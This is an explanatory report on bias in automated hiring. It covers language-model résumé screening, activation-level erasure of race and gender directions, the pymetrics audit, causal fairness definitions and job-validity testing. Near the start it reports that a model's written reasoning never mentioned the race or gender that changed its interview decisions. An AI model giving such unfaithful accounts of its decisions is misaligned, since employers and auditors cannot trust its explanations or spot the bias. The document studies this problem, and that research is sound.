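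Researchers gave models real information technology résumés with names that signalled different races and genders, and asked which candidates to interview. Each prompt contained one of four warnings against bias. With simple instructions, the four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of 2 percentage points or less. When the researchers added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

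Asking these three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone in that last test, so the researchers had to replace it with an older version. An employer that checked only one version of its prompt could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about another.

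All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, so the models were not simply repeating the best-known historical biases against Black people and women. The researchers suspected that praise for diversity on the careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps were about the same size after they removed it.

Removing names was not enough either. When the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the problem. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning mentioned neither.

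### Erasing a direction inside a model

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and moving in a particular direction often corresponds to a change in meaning. Karvonen and Marks looked for the directions that correspond to race and gender and neutralized them.

They ran the model on artificial texts about people of two groups and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between the averages, adjusted for how much each number usually varies and scaled to length 1, gave a direction u. They then found how far each group's average lay along u and took the midpoint, b. Whenever the model processed a résumé, they replaced each activation v with

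v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u is the activation's position along the direction u. If one group's average position is 1 and the other's is 3, the edit moves every activation to position 2 and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The researchers did this in every layer of the model and for every piece of text. Setting the position to zero instead made some models unable to give valid answers.

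The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked for the résumés with college affiliations, although the researchers had calculated the directions from different texts. This suggests that the models had been responding to race rather than to something else about the colleges. Nguyen and Tan had earlier tried to erase racial information from two small models, which roughly halved the bias but didn't work well on prompts with a different format.

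On MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, the edit lowered two models' scores by less than half a percentage point and two Gemma 3 models' scores by 1.1 and 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's activations, so an employer that rents a closed model needs the developer's help to apply it. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders, and their prompts usually had no detailed job description. They measured whether similar candidates got interviews at similar rates but didn't measure whether the models chose good candidates. Developers have since replaced all the commercial models in the study.

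Removing a gender direction from word representations doesn't always hide gender. When Parasurama and Sedoc tried representations that other researchers had altered this way, the score for telling men's résumés from women's fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. Parasurama and Sedoc were trying to hide all information about gender, which is harder than preventing it from changing a decision.

### When skill itself carries group information

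A small calculation shows what erasure can do to a job-relevant feature. Take the population in which 60% of men and 40% of women are skilled, while 40% of men and 10% of women play lacrosse. Suppose a vendor edits the two features so that no weighted sum of them has a different average for men and women. Only one combination, apart from multiples of it, meets this requirement:

3 (if skilled) − 2 (if the applicant plays lacrosse)

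Men average 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 1, and women average 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.

| Applicant | Value after editing |
|---|---|
| Skilled, doesn't play | 3 |
| Skilled, plays | 1 |
| Unskilled, doesn't play | 0 |
| Unskilled, plays | −2 |

The edit penalizes lacrosse to cancel out men's greater skill. Two equally skilled applicants now get different values if only one of them plays lacrosse, even though the sport has no effect on their work. Because the four values are all different, a more flexible model could still recover exactly who plays lacrosse and therefore who is probably a man. LEACE, an erasure method that Karvonen and Marks describe, likewise guarantees only that a linear classifier can't recover the characteristic.

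The conflict arises because skill and sex are correlated in this population. Any method that hides sex completely must also hide some of the information about skill. Averaging sex out preserves the information about skill, but men and women still have different average scores. An employer must choose between these results, and may not know whether a feature measures skill.

None of these methods repairs a label that measures the wrong thing. Suppose that 40% of women and 10% of men have taken a career break, that breaks have no effect on performance, and that managers subtract 0.2 for a break but otherwise treat men and women alike. A predictor fitted with sex and career breaks gives sex no weight and breaks a weight of −0.2, so averaging out sex changes nothing and women still score 6 points lower on average. Deleting career breaks would help, but the vendor would need to know that breaks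 don't affect performance, and it couldn't learn this from the records, where breaks do predict who was hired.

### The pymetrics study

The largest study of a deployed hiring tool shows how a vendor can try to remove bias and still leave large differences between groups. The vendor, pymetrics, uses models to score online games that contain no obvious information about race, and it adjusts each model to avoid adverse impact. It paid outside researchers to inspect seven models, and they confirmed that it had made this adjustment during training. Bommasani and colleagues then examined what the models recommended in practice, using data on 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

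Taken together, the results looked acceptable. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest rate was 90% of the highest, well above four fifths, and earlier research by pymetrics reached a similar conclusion.

Such totals can hide differences that cancel out. For example, if two positions each have 100 Black and 100 white applicants, and the model for one recommends 80 white and 40 Black applicants while the model for the other does the reverse, each group's overall rate is 60%. US guidelines call for assessing adverse impact job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for every position where at least 30 applicants from the group had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the group's selection rate was less than four fifths of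 the highest group's and the difference was statistically significant.

| Group | Positions examined | Adverse impact | After correcting for the number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Even after the correction for chance findings, about one position in ten had adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received 39,986 applications from Black people, or 25.9% of all they submitted. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have passed. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was higher, at 29,320, because many more of them applied.

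About 60% of the applications had no information on race. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted the people affected and missed some positions that had too few known applicants from a group to test. People who state their race may also differ from those who don't, so the percentages may not hold for everyone.

The same applicants also tended to fail repeatedly. Game results stay on file for 330 days, so someone who applies for several jobs within that time is usually judged on the same results. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten, more than would happen if their decisions were unrelated. To see whether these people were unsuitable for every job, the researchers used 495 models to score 939 applicants, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them.

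The study doesn't explain why adverse impact remained after the vendor's adjustments. Perhaps the models passed checks on pymetrics' test group, but the people who later applied for a particular job differed from that group. Bommasani and colleagues could not see enough of how pymetrics developed the models to tell whether a fairer alternative was available.

They also did not measure validity, so the study can't show whether the game features reflected a trait the job needs or were proxies for race. To find out, researchers would need to know how well people with different game results later did the job.

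## Using causal models to separate features from proxies

Erasing group information can remove some of what a vendor knows about skill, while averaging sex out leaves a penalty for career breaks in place. Both problems arise because these methods use correlations without accounting for why a feature is correlated with sex. In a causal approach, the modeller first explains these correlations with a diagram of how the protected characteristic, the features, skill and the label affect one another, then decides which routes from the characteristic to the score are acceptable and looks for a score that uses only those.

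### Following a change of sex

The diagram for the running example has two parts:

sex → hired ← skill → job performance

sex → lacrosse → score

The first line describes the old managers. Lacrosse got a weight of 0.08 because they preferred men. Once the vendor has fixed that weight, an applicant's sex can affect the score only along the second line.

To measure this effect, a researcher imagines changing applicants' sex and letting everything that depends on it change too. If all the applicants were men, 40% would play lacrosse, and if all were women, 10% would. Changing sex therefore changes the share who play by 30 percentage points and the average score by 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024, or 2.4 points. This is an average across applicants whose scores change by 8 points, because they would take up or give up lacrosse, and applicants whose scores stay the same. Because this is an intervention in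 Pearl's sense, the result depends on the diagram as well as the records.

### Justified and suspect routes

In the 1970s, graduate departments at Berkeley accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and within departments they were admitted at about the same rate as men or a slightly higher one. Whether this clears the university of bias depends on whether it is legitimate for sex to affect admission through the choice of department.

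Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, turn this judgement into a definition. They call a variable "resolving" if the protected characteristic affects it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A score R has unresolved discrimination if some chain of arrows

A → … → R

leads from the characteristic A to the score without passing through a resolving variable. They describe this as the sceptic's view, since every route is suspect until someone justifies it. If lacrosse is not a resolving variable, the vendor's score has unresolved discrimination. The score 0.1 + 0.4 (if skilled) does not, because sex has no effect on skill in the original population.

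Their other definition, proxy discrimination, starts from the opposite presumption. It accepts every route except those through a feature that someone has named as a proxy. If Q is the proxy, a score is free of proxy discrimination when

P(R | do(Q = q)) = P(R | do(Q = q′))

for all values q and q′. In words, setting the proxy to a different value for everyone must leave the distribution of scores unchanged. If everyone played lacrosse, all scores would be 8 points higher than if nobody did, so the vendor's score fails. The difference is 8 points instead of 2.4 because the intervention changes lacrosse directly.

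Deleting a proxy is not always enough to pass. Suppose the vendor names career breaks as a proxy, and a break costs an applicant two years of experience. A score that gives 3 points per year of experience then takes 6 points from everyone who had a break, even if breaks are not among its features. Kilbertus and colleagues would keep the proxy as an input and use it to cancel its own influence:

score = 3 × (years of experience + 2 (if the applicant took a break))

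This credits people with experience they don't have, which makes sense only if the missing years don't matter to the job. The vendor also has to know that a break causes a loss of two years. Comparing people with and without breaks could give the wrong number, because sex may affect both breaks and experience.

### The same applicant as the other sex

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask what would have happened to each individual. Let A be the protected characteristic, X the other features and U the background causes that A does not affect, such as talent. A score Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

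P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every score y and every other value a′ of the characteristic. The left side describes the applicant's score as things are. The right side describes the score the same applicant would have had with the other value. To calculate it, the modeller uses the applicant's record to estimate U, changes A, and then works out the features and score again.

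In the running example, 40% of men and 10% of women play lacrosse, so at most a quarter of the men who play, and possibly none, would also have played as women. The expected score of a man who plays would therefore be 6 to 8 points lower had he been a woman. The records can't narrow that range, but the score is unfair by this definition anywhere in it.

A score that uses only things a protected characteristic does not affect is always counterfactually fair, but there may be few such things. Kusner and colleagues found none in their main example, which predicts first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, because they believed that race and sex affected both entrance exam results and earlier grades. One of their solutions was to estimate an unrecorded variable, "knowledge", that race and sex do not affect. Another was to use only the part of each result that race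 and sex did not explain. Both predicted grades less accurately than a model that simply left out race and sex. The typical error was 0.929 using knowledge and 0.918 using the unexplained parts, compared with 0.894 for the simpler model.

The second solution in effect compares people with their own group. In hiring, a woman five points above the women's average on a test would get the same score as a man five points above the men's average. This corrects for a test that marks all women down by the same amount. But if the test measures skill accurately, the employer may turn down the more skilled of two applicants.

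### When sex affects skill

These definitions begin to disagree once sex affects something the job needs. Take the population in which 60% of men and 40% of women are skilled, and suppose the difference exists because men have had more training. The diagram now includes the route

sex → skill → score

and a predictor of "hired" fitted without sex gives

score = 0.063 + 0.435 (if skilled) + 0.077 (if the applicant plays lacrosse)

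The table compares this score with others, treating skill as a resolving variable and lacrosse as the only named proxy. One of the other scores uses the verb "executed", which Amazon's models favoured and which men are assumed to use more often.

| Score based on | Counterfactually fair | Free of unresolved discrimination | Free of proxy discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and lacrosse | No | No | No |
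| Skill and "executed" | No | No | Yes |
| Skill alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing (everyone gets 0.3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verb passes the last test only because nobody thought to list it as a proxy. With thousands of words in a résumé, a vendor that has to name every proxy will miss many. If the vendor instead has to justify every feature it uses, it will have to give up many useful ones.

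Path-specific effects measure how much of the influence travels along each route. The effect through lacrosse is the change in women's average score if they had the lacrosse habits they would have had as men but kept their own skill:

E[score(skill as women, lacrosse as men)] − E[score(skill as women, lacrosse as women)]

This is 0.268 − 0.245, or 2.3 points. Changing skill as well raises the average to 0.355, so another 8.7 points come through skill. Path-specific fairness allows effects along some paths and requires the effect along the others to be zero.

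The split is less clear when features work in combination. With a cut-off of 0.5, only skilled lacrosse players pass, who make up 24% of men and 4% of women. If women first get men's chance of being skilled, their pass rate rises to 6%, so skill explains 2 points of the 20-point gap. If they first get men's lacrosse habits, their pass rate rises to 16%, and the change in skill then adds 8 points. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) averages the two orders, which would attribute 5 points to skill and 15 to lacrosse. Averaging is a reasonable convention, but no fact about the population makes this split the correct one.

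The calculation also can't show whether the route through skill is acceptable. An employer that needs skilled staff has a good reason to accept it. But if that employer had denied women the training, it could hardly excuse the gap by calling skill a resolving variable.

### One changed arrow

Suppose instead that sex has no effect on whether someone plays lacrosse. In certain towns, half of the men and half of the women play, and nobody elsewhere does. The firm happened to recruit 80% of its male applicants from those towns but only 20% of its female applicants. Again, 40% of the male applicants and 10% of the female applicants play. If the managers behave as before, the records of sex, skill, lacrosse and hiring are identical to those in the running example.

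In this version, changing an applicant's sex would not change whether they play lacrosse. The vendor's original score, with its 8 points for lacrosse, is now counterfactually fair and free of unresolved discrimination. Yet women still score 2.4 points lower on average, and lacrosse still earns points only because the managers favoured men. The score fails only the test for proxy discrimination, which doesn't depend on why men play more. Researchers call this kind of association between sex and lacrosse a spurious effect, and *Fair Enough?* (2023) discusses causal analyses that include such effects.

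The modeller could tell the two versions apart by recording applicants' home towns, but only after suspecting that towns mattered. Causal methods therefore have to assume that no important cause is missing. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no test based only on records can always determine whether the most accurate score has unresolved discrimination. In their proof, two diagrams generate the same data and the same best score, but the score has unresolved discrimination in only one of them. The match requires an exact coincidence, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such coincidences arise naturally when people design predictors.

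Even experiments can't fully confirm counterfactual claims, so Kusner and colleagues recommend treating the causal models behind those claims as provisional. When several models are plausible, a vendor can look for a score that is approximately fair under all of them.

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) reduces what a modeller has to know. Its standard fairness model sorts variables into a few groups: the protected characteristic, the outcome, the mediators that the characteristic may affect, and the confounders that it does not affect. The modeller needn't work out how variables within a group affect one another, such as whether education affects experience. But someone would still have to record home towns and put them in the right group.

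### Hiring by lottery

Even with a correct diagram, a causal definition can require strange decisions. Suppose that, in the population where men have had more training, an employer sees only sex and skill, and being a man never makes anyone less skilled. Every skilled woman would then also have been skilled as a man. A third of the unskilled women would have been skilled as men, and a third of the skilled men would have been unskilled as women.

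Counterfactual fairness requires each applicant's chance of a job to equal the average chance they would have had as the other sex. A skilled woman must therefore have the same chance as a skilled man. A skilled man's chance must equal two thirds of a skilled woman's plus one third of an unskilled woman's, so unskilled women must have that same chance too. An unskilled woman's chance must equal one third of a skilled man's plus two thirds of an unskilled man's, so unskilled men must also have it. Because every applicant must have the same chance, the employer has to hold a lottery.

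With 300 jobs to fill, the lottery would hire 150 skilled people and 150 women on average. The employer could instead hire 200 skilled women and 100 skilled men, which is better for anyone who values skill, the number of women hired, or both.

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove general results of this kind. In their main example, about college admissions, race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect their preparation for college and their test results. All decision-makers want students who will graduate, and some also value racial diversity to varying degrees. For almost every distribution of applicants, if a policy satisfies any of several causal definitions of fairness, including path-specific fairness, there is another policy that all these decision-makers would prefer. In a simulation with 100,000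 applicants, both counterfactual fairness and a version of path-specific fairness led to admission by lottery. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race didn't affect age, it could select people by age but not by test results.

The lottery result has exceptions. For example, if race changed everyone's test result by the same amount, the college could set a different pass mark for each group and still satisfy the definition. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects would be rare.

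Plečko and Bareinboim's framework suggests another way to avoid a lottery, which is to treat a mediator or confounder as a business necessity. If skill counts as one, the employer may select on skill and fill all 300 jobs with skilled people. Closing the route through lacrosse then doesn't lower the expected value of the hires, because lacrosse has no bearing on job performance. This is consistent with the general theorem, whose conditions exclude forbidden routes that make no difference to an applicant's expected value. The theorem does apply when a route mixes bias with real information about the job, as a test result might. Closing such a route lowers the expected value of the hires even if the diagram is right.

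Some people might accept that tradeoff because they think it is wrong in itself for race to influence a decision along a certain route. The theorem doesn't account for this view, since it ranks policies by whom they admit and how those people do. Nilforoshan and colleagues prefer to state the desired outcomes openly and choose the policy that best achieves them. This also requires causal knowledge, because the college has to predict the effects of its decisions. People would have to agree on how much each outcome matters, too.

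### Can anyone change only sex?

All of these definitions except proxy discrimination require the modeller to imagine changing a person's sex or race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this misunderstands what sex is. Causal diagrams assume modularity, meaning that each arrow represents a mechanism someone could change without altering the others. A diagram with arrows from sex to choice of department and from sex to admission treats sex as a trait that would mean the same thing even if men and women chose the same departments.

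Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to drawing an arrow from being Catholic to attending Mass. The arrow would let a researcher imagine all Catholics going to a Saturday service at a synagogue while "Catholic" kept its present meaning, even though Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. In the same way, they think the expectations that steer women away from mathematics are part of what being a woman means in this society, rather than separate effects of it.

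They add that without such social patterns, sex discrimination would not be the special kind of wrong it is. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind. If society also steered those people away from mathematics, rejecting them would mean something different. So the "indirect effects" in a diagram help explain why the "direct effect" is objectionable, and separating the two may not help decide what is discriminatory. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would instead diagram what makes up a social category, then argue about which ways of acting on it are wrong.

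Kusner and colleagues had earlier considered it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treated "changing sex" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. This defends talking about sex as a cause, but researchers must still decide which changes to include, and different choices could give different effects.

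Weinberger (2023) argues in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that correspondence experiments change a signal of race, the applicant's name, and not race itself. The results are informative because employers treat the name as a sign of race, which can be true even if race is socially constructed. Collier's test at St George's worked the same way.

Weinberger limits his analysis to cases where people or institutions detect someone's race, and says that discrimination through indirect proxies is more complicated. He also rejects replacing race with the employer's perception of it throughout a causal diagram, because an employer's perception at a first meeting can't have caused the qualifications the applicant already has. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, also examine the view that the relevant cause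 is a perception of race.

The objection therefore matters least for changes to an application. An auditor can add lacrosse to a form and see the score rise by 8 points without any theory of what sex is. Kilbertus and colleagues defined proxy discrimination in terms of the proxy partly because it is hard to conceive of intervening on sex or race. The objection matters more for the route through skill, where the modeller has to imagine what education and training someone would have had if they had been the other sex.

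### A test on artificial résumés

Path-specific effects are also used outside hiring, as in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025), but few studies appear to apply them to real hiring records. Yu and colleagues point out that real résumé collections usually lack applicants' race and sex, which their owners withhold for privacy. Yu and colleagues therefore built 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations.

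Yu and colleagues drew each person's gender, race, age, state and education from a US Census Bureau survey, estimated years of experience from a long-running study of households, and picked names to match gender, age and race. Language models then scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for a job in that occupation. The researchers counted education and experience as job-relevant, and names and states as proxies. They estimated the effects of gender and race for 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and characteristic.

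In 53 of the 120 cases, the characteristic affected scores through both qualifications and proxies. In six cases it had a measurable effect only through qualifications, and in another six only through proxies. Direct and indirect effects roughly cancelled out in six cases, so an audit that compared average scores would have found little or no difference.

The most common finding is harder to interpret. In 49 of the 80 cases where résumés had no photograph, Yu and colleagues found a direct effect of gender or race, meaning one that passed through neither qualifications nor proxies. They suggest that the models inferred gender or race from names or education and used it. But an effect that depends on the name should count as a proxy effect. If the recorded variables fully determined the models' input, holding them fixed would leave no direct effect. One possible explanation for the remaining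 effect is that the researchers merged the values of variables with many categories, which may have hidden some of the information in names. Part of the direct effect would then be a proxy effect.

The sample could also distort the path through qualifications, because Yu and colleagues drew their profiles from people who already had jobs. If employers had demanded more of women than of men, the women in the sample would be more qualified than the women who apply.

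Yu and colleagues acknowledge that sorting features into qualifications and proxies is a judgement that may differ between countries and jobs. They also haven't shown that their method recovers the true amount of bias, which nobody knows for a real model. They propose building models with a known bias, such as a penalty for certain names, and checking whether the method traces that bias to the right causal path.

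## Testing whether a feature is related to the job

A causal diagram can show skill as a good reason to hire someone, but an employer still has to find out which features measure skill. This requires evidence from the work itself, because hiring records only show whom managers chose.

### Starting from the work

A job analysis is a systematic description of what people in a job do. An analyst watches them work, interviews them and their supervisors, and lists their tasks. Workers may then rate how often they do each task and how much harm a mistake would do. The analyst works out what knowledge and abilities the important tasks require. If the job in the running example is programming, the list might include finding faults in other people's code, which requires the ability to read code, but none of the tasks would involve lacrosse.

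Unlike software that fits a predictor, the analyst starts with the job's tasks and doesn't need to know whom the firm hired, so the old managers' preference for men can't enter through the label. It can still enter through the analyst's interviews, for instance if supervisors insist that the job requires someone who fits in with the team.

A feature can affect who gets hired even if it has nothing to do with the job. Li and colleagues cite an ethnographic study of elite professional services firms in which a recruiter said, "Anyone who plays squash I love". At such a firm, adding squash to an application could get the applicant an interview, and an experiment that changed only that entry would detect the effect. A job analysis would still show that squash is of no use in the work.

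### Three kinds of validity evidence

US federal guidelines from 1978 recognize three ways to show that a selection method is related to a job. The table paraphrases their definitions. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, quotes these definitions to criticize the guidelines.

| Kind of validity | What the employer has to show | Result for lacrosse |
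|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | The method predicts important parts of people's behaviour at work | Depends on the measure of performance and the people studied |
| Content | The method's content represents important parts of the job | None, since programmers don't play lacrosse at work |
| Construct | The method measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job | None, unless lacrosse reveals such a characteristic |

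Criterion-related evidence is a correlation, so the problems that distort a predictor can also distort the study meant to check it. Suppose supervisors in the running example give good ratings to all the skilled men the firm hired, half of the skilled women and none of the unskilled men. A researcher could then find that lacrosse players get higher, lower or equal ratings.

| Outcome | People studied | Players | Others |
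|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | All applicants | 36% | 28% |
| Skilled | People hired | 78% | 86% |
| Rated good | People hired | 72% | 64% |
| Skilled | All applicants | 50% | 50% |

An employer could answer its question with the data in the last row, but no employer has them. The first row wouldn't count as criterion-related evidence because being hired is not behaviour at work, but supervisors' ratings might. With 3,000 hires in the same proportions, the gap in the third row would easily be statistically significant, and lacrosse would appear to be a valid sign of good performance.

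Splitting the data by sex would expose this mistake. Among the men hired, 75% of players and non-players alike have good ratings, and among the women, 50% do. But the split works only because sex is the source of the correlation. If supervisors also favoured people from wealthy families, and those people played more lacrosse, players would still have better ratings within each sex.

To get content evidence, the employer could give every applicant a short program with a bug and ask them to fix it. This kind of test, called a work sample, doesn't depend on whom the firm hired before or how anyone rated them. Someone still has to choose the tasks and mark the answers, preferably without seeing the applicants' names. A work sample also measures what applicants can do now, so it can exclude people who would learn the task in their first week.

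A vendor might use construct evidence to defend lacrosse as a predictor, arguing that playing the sport is a sign of teamwork. The vendor would have to show that the job requires teamwork and that players have more of it than other people. A researcher could check the second claim by observing players and other people in a group exercise. Even if players did have more teamwork, lacrosse might be a poor measure of it. In the alternative population where lacrosse taught teamwork, 100 players and 150 other applicants had it, so most of the people with teamwork didn't play. An employer with a good group exercise could use its results to select people and wouldn't need to ask about lacrosse.

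### Hiring by lottery near the cut-off

A criterion-related study requires information about how rejected applicants would have performed. An employer can get some of it by hiring at random among applicants near the cutoff. Suppose it normally accepts everyone with a score above 0.5. For a few months, it could accept everyone above 0.55, reject everyone below 0.45 and draw lots for the people in between.

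The employer picks at random from the middle band, so the people it hires are a fair sample of everyone in it. Sex and skill no longer affect hiring within the band, which removes the distortion that made lacrosse players look less skilled than other hires. Each person in the band also has a known chance of being hired, so the employer can reweight its records without guessing how managers decided.

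The lottery can show whether lacrosse players perform better or worse than others, but not whether lacrosse is the reason, because nobody assigned people to play. Knowing the difference in performance may be enough for an employer choosing among applicants who don't yet know what the employer rewards.

A lottery needs many people to test one feature. An employer would need to hire about 600 players and 600 others at random to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference in the share of skilled people. That is more people than applied in the running example. Detecting a difference three times as large would take about a ninth as many hires. The results also apply only to people near the cut-off. An applicant with a score of 0.1 might be excellent, but the employer would never find out because the lottery excludes them. Widening the band would provide this information, but the employer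 would also hire more people who are likely to fail.

Applicants can be harmed too. One may leave a secure job for one they can't do, and someone who would have done it well may lose the place. These harms are easier to justify near the cut-off, where the scores give little reason to prefer one person to another. A lottery for interviews, like the one Cowgill studied, puts a few hours of an applicant's time at risk instead of a job, but it shows only who passes the interview. Where poor work could injure someone, everyone in the lottery should first have to meet a safe minimum standard.

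### A bonus for uncertainty

Drawing lots gives every applicant in the band the same chance, including those who resemble people the employer already knows a lot about. Li and colleagues designed a predictor that instead favours the applicants the employer can learn most from. They tested it on 88,666 applications made between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in business and data analysis at a Fortune 500 company. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their details, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

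The researchers compared two predictors that each estimated the chance that the company would hire an applicant if it interviewed them. They trained both on people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then had each select as many later applicants as the recruiters had. After every 100 applicants, the researchers added any new outcomes to the training records.

The ordinary predictor ranked people by their estimated chance alone. The exploring predictor used

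score = estimated chance + 1.96 × B(x)

where B(x) is a bonus for unusual features:

B(x) = √((x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is the list of the applicant's features, x̄ is the average of each feature, and V measures how much the features vary, summed over everyone in the training records. The bonus is large when an applicant differs from the average in ways that are rare in those records.

Suppose the predictor uses a single yes-or-no feature, whether an applicant has a certain degree, and 100 of 2,500 past interviewees had it. An applicant with the degree gets a bonus of 0.19, and one without it gets 0.01. If 400 interviewees had the degree, the bonus for having it would be only 0.09. The bonus is therefore larger for applicants unlike past interviewees, and it shrinks as more people like them are interviewed. Statisticians call this an upper confidence bound method, because it scores applicants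 at the top of the range of plausible estimates.

| Chosen by | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share the firm would hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary predictor | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring predictor | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

About 13% of applicants in this period were Black or Hispanic. The ordinary predictor chose far fewer of them than the recruiters did, and the exploring predictor chose far more. Yet both predictors seemed much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire.

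The hiring rate for recruiters' choices is observed, but the rates for the predictors' choices are estimates, because the company never interviewed most of the applicants the predictors selected. Li and colleagues made these estimates by reweighting the outcomes of similar applicants who did get interviews. They also looked at interviewed applicants alone, ranking them with a model of the recruiters' choices. When this model and a predictor placed different applicants in the top half, the company had hired about 17% of those placed there only by the predictor and 6% or 7% of those placed there only by the recruiter model.

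Both predictors could see race and sex, so the exploring predictor could give someone a bonus for belonging to a group that was rare in the records. An employer that did this would treat applicants differently by race. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and sex, the Black and Hispanic share of the exploring predictor's choices fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and its estimated hiring rate fell slightly. They also forced the ordinary predictor's choices to match the applicants' racial make-up within each batch of 100. Its estimated hiring rate dropped to about 10%. They attribute the drop to having to choose a fixed number from each group even when a batch contained few strong candidates from that group.

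The study's main weakness is its label, "would be hired if interviewed", which depends on the judgement of the company's own interviewers. In the running example, exploring with this label would only make the estimate of the managers' penalty for women more precise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' discretion may bias their measure. They had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period. In a small sample of hires with ratings, people whom recruiters were more likely to interview were less likely to get the top rating, while neither predictor's scores were clearly related to it.

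The company never used either predictor, so each could learn only from applicants it chose whom the recruiters had also interviewed. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either one learned during the 16 months they examined. They therefore ran a simulation in which Black applicants became steadily more likely to be hired. The exploring predictor adjusted to this change much sooner, because the ordinary one rarely chose Black applicants and gathered little data on them. The real data support the narrower conclusion that exploring would greatly change who got an interview while modestly lowering the estimated hiring rate.

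### Recruiters who differ in leniency

An employer may already have something like a lottery without having planned one. If it assigns applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters are stricter than others, the outcome for borderline applicants depends on which recruiter they happen to get.

Suppose that out of every 100 applicants, a strict recruiter interviews 20, of whom the firm hires 6, and a lenient recruiter interviews 30, of whom it hires 8. The two sets of applicants are alike on average, so the extra interviews explain the extra hires. The success rate among people whom only the lenient recruiter would interview is

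(8 − 6) / (30 − 20) = 20%

compared with 30% for the strict recruiter's choices. This calculation requires the lenient recruiter to interview everyone the strict one would have interviewed. The recruiter must also have no other influence on the result, such as coaching applicants before their interviews.

At the company that Li and colleagues studied, a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. Leniency was unrelated to the race, sex or education of the applicants each recruiter was assigned, as expected if assignment was random. If recruiters could spot good applicants, those chosen by strict recruiters should have been more likely to be hired. Unlike in the example above, they weren't, which suggests that recruiters weren't using valuable information missing from the records. This makes the reweighted estimates more believable.

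Li and colleagues then compared how often the company hired borderline applicants with high and low scores. It hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring predictor and 6.3% of those with low scores. For the ordinary predictor, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both gaps favour the predictors, but the standard errors are large enough that either could be due to chance. The ordinary predictor's scores showed a clearer difference by race. Only 4.5% of the borderline applicants it scored highly were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9% of those with low scores.

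The same method could test whether playing lacrosse is related to the job, by comparing borderline applicants who play with those who don't. It needs no experiment, and nobody gets worse treatment for the sake of research. But it works only for borderline cases, and a firm needs many recruiters and thousands of applicants to get a precise answer. A firm that finds large differences between its recruiters also has a good reason to reduce them, which would gradually remove the differences the method relies on.

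### When managers overrule a test

Employers often introduce a test at some sites before others, so researchers can compare people hired with and without it. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, made this comparison at 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test was an online questionnaire about technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and situations at work. Its provider had chosen questions whose answers correlated with later performance, much as users of the weighted application blank did. Managers saw a green, yellow or red score for each applicant but could still hire anyone.

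The median worker at these firms stayed only 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training. Using data on nearly 266,000 hires, Hoffman and colleagues found that the test lengthened employment by just over 25%, after they adjusted for differences between locations, trends at each location and local unemployment. That is about twice the 12% gain at the retailer Autor and Scarborough studied, but the estimate fell to about 14% when Hoffman and colleagues counted only completed jobs. The firms chose to buy the test, so other firms might benefit less.

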